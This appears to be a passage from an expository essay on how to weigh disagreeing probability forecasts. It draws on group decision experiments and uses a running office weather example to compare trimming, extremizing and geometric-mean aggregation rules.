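A pair that gave each impression its proper weight would reach √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), or 1.28 in the first case and 1.02 in the second, so even a poor partner would do no harm. The trouble, as *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains, is that the strength of an impression and its reliability reach the listener as a single ratio, and the listener can't separate them. The weaker partner is in effect overconfident. If both partners' confidence had matched their accuracy, the weaker one would have sounded less sure,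 and multiplying their odds, as Upco does, would have given the best possible result. (This assumes that their visual errors are independent, which is easier to believe of two pairs of eyes than of two forecasters with the same charts.)

People may not correct for this even when they know who is better. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015), Mahmoodi and colleagues tested pairs in Denmark, Iran and China on a similar task. Partners gave their two opinions nearly equal weight however much they differed in ability, even when the researchers told them about the gap or paid them for joint accuracy. The review *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that equal treatment may avoid conflict or spread responsibility for hard decisions. It adds that members of small groups match each other's displays of confidence, which makes differences in ability harder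 to see.

Yaniv's students gave the opinions of equals too little weight, whereas the stronger partners in these pairs gave the opinions of weaker partners too much. The students answered privately at a computer, while the pairs had to agree. The weaker partner relies too much on their own opinion in both settings. Surprisingly, the stronger partner gives way when the two must agree, probably for social reasons.

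Following the more confident person is not a reliable solution. *Does interaction matter?* tested a rule that always picked the more confident partner's answer. How well the rule worked depended on how similar the partners' abilities were, and when their abilities were dissimilar, it did far worse than letting them talk.

Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, came closer to your situation by pairing people according to how confident they generally are. Their 105 pairs of students answered two-option general-knowledge questions. In one condition, each person saw the other's answer and confidence rating and then answered again alone. In another, they discussed the question and agreed on an answer. These are the gains in accuracy over the first, individual answers, in percentage points:

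| Pair | Saw the partner's answer and confidence | Discussed the question |
|---|---|---|
| Both generally unconfident | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| One of each | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Both generally confident | 5.9 | 10.4 |

Answering twice without any contact produced no significant gain. Pairs with one confident and one unconfident member gained more than twice as much from talking as from seeing each other's numbers, which supports asking your colleague what the 0.99 is based on. The evidence isn't strong, because each test had only ten usable questions and measured accuracy rather unreliably, and the discussion always came after the numbers-only condition.

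Talking also has a risk, because you could leave the discussion surer of yourself without having learned anything about the rain. In *The social transmission of overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested in six studies whether people adjust their self-assessments to the confidence around them, and found that overconfidence spreads.

### Trimming a group of forecasts

With more than two forecasters, you can compare each one with the rest. Suppose you put tomorrow's chance of rain at 0.40, and four colleagues in your office put it at 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.99. The average is 0.538, so the office's combined forecast favors rain, although only the colleague at 0.99 thinks rain is more likely than not.

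*Trimming* means dropping the most extreme forecasts and averaging the rest. Dropping the highest and lowest leaves 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, which average 0.45. Trimming works well with overconfident forecasters because they can't gain influence by exaggerating. The result would be 0.45 whether your colleague said 0.60 or 0.9999.

Trimming also discards the forecast of someone who has good reason to be extreme. If your colleague has phoned the captain of a ship upwind, 0.45 is a bad forecast because it leaves out the best information in the office. Trimming therefore makes sense only if you have some reason to think that extreme forecasts in your office are usually mistakes.

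People trim without being told to, but in a self-centred way. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, showed people two, four or eight other opinions and found that they heavily discounted the ones far from their own. The opinions still made them more accurate, but less so than they could have. If everyone in the office did this, you would discount your colleague's opinion and your colleague would discount everyone else's. Dropping both ends of the group's range instead gives the same answer whoever does it. It also satisfies Independence, since you can adopt the rule before anyone has looked at a chart.

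The number of people who disagree with you should also matter. Yaniv et al. (2012) note that people give about the same total weight to two other opinions as to eight. Kelly's mathematician would make this mistake by losing no more confidence when eight colleagues independently reject the proof than when two do.

### Extremizing an average

*Extremizing* means pushing an average away from 0.5, for example by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. The office average of 0.538 has odds of 1.16. Squaring them gives 1.36, which is a credence of 0.58. Trimming lowered the forecast, but extremizing raises it and so makes your colleague's influence slightly worse.

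Moving the average forecast further from 0.5 makes more sense when each forecaster holds part of the evidence. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and five forecasters who have each studied something different all give a 0.70 chance of rain. Each forecast has odds of 2.33, and multiplying the five together gives odds of 69, or a credence of 0.986. The average is only 0.70, which would be right if all five had used exactly the same evidence in the same way. Most groups fall somewhere in between, so the average's odds should be raised to a power between 1 and 5. Squaring the odds would give 0.84.

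Extremizing away from 0.5 also assumes that you would forecast 0.5 if you knew nothing. If it rains on only 30% of days, a forecast of 0.40 is evidence *for* rain. Five forecasters who each reach 0.40 from separate evidence should together arrive at about 0.80, but squaring the odds of their average lowers it to 0.31.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Baron, Mellers and colleagues add a reason for doing so that doesn't depend on forecasters having separate evidence. A forecaster who should say 0.98 has much more room to err downward than upward, so random errors tend to pull an average toward 0.5. They note that this arguably doesn't affect the geometric mean of odds, since odds have no upper limit.

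That is a point in favour of the geometric mean, but the five office forecasts show its drawback:

| Rule | If your colleague says 0.99 | If your colleague says 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic mean, odds squared | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.66 | 0.83 |

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested a version of the geometric mean on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. Their rule in effect took the geometric mean of the odds and then extremized it, and it beat the arithmetic mean and other common rules. This doesn't show that the geometric mean is better by itself, because the winning rule also extremized. It also doesn't show that your office should use the rule, because people in a large forecasting project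 know different things, and a single reckless forecast among hundreds has little effect. Your five people all read the same charts, and the one who said 0.99 has much more influence on the combined forecast.

Simple averaging is hard to beat. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* analyses a prediction contest with 2,231 players. Only 16% did better than the average group of five, 5% did better than the average group of ten, and six people beat the whole crowd. So if you have nine other forecasts, ignoring them makes sense only if you think you are in the top 5%.

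Arithmetic guarantees part of this success. Under the Brier score, the average of several forecasts never scores worse than the mean of their individual scores. If you and your colleague put the chance of rain at 0.40 and 0.99, the average forecast of 0.695 scores 0.087 better than the mean of your two scores whether or not it rains, even if you both chose your numbers at random. A pair is more impressive when it beats its *better* member, as Bahrami's well-matched pairs did. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* notes that picking the best judges usually beats simple averaging if you have enough data to identify them.

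### What average accuracy can settle

A defender of steadfastness can accept all of these results. They show which policies work well over many disagreements, but you want to know what to believe about rain tomorrow. Yaniv's figure of 0.44 was an average of weights that varied from question to question. In the Suez example the best weight was 0.48, but it would have been 0.07 if the canal had opened in 1900. Anyone who used 0.44 every time would have been slightly or badly wrong on nearly every question while doing well overall.

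Kelly argues that whoever read the charts correctly should revise their opinion less. This is a claim about what the evidence supports, so experiments on averages cannot refute it. But experiments can test Kelly's further claim that people who reason well have some ability to tell that they have.

In the earlier example with two possible readings of the charts, you would have to recognise the right one more than 75% of the time to do better than by meeting halfway. Yaniv's third experiment gives some idea of how well people can do this. Yaniv made up advice for 76 people by adding years to their own answers or subtracting them, so that half of it pointed toward the truth and half away from it. They could tell the difference only slightly, moving about 34% of the way toward the helpful advice and 28% of the way toward the misleading advice.

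Those people were guessing dates, and trained forecasters may be better at noticing when they have read a chart well. You could test this by asking forecasters to mark, before the weather arrives, the disagreements in which they feel sure the other person is wrong. If they were right in 90% of those cases, Kelly's position would look much stronger in practice. If they were right in 55%, it would be hard to justify staying at 0.40 just because your own reading felt convincing.

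You also have to decide which results apply to you. Your disagreement belongs to several groups: all disagreements between equals, disagreements between weather forecasters, and days when you say 0.40 and this colleague says 0.99. The best weight to give your colleague's forecast may differ between groups. The narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer cases. The experiments mostly concern the broadest group, with students answering questions they knew little about. These results are a reasonable starting point if you know nothing else about your colleague, but even a short record of your colleague's forecasts should soon count for more.
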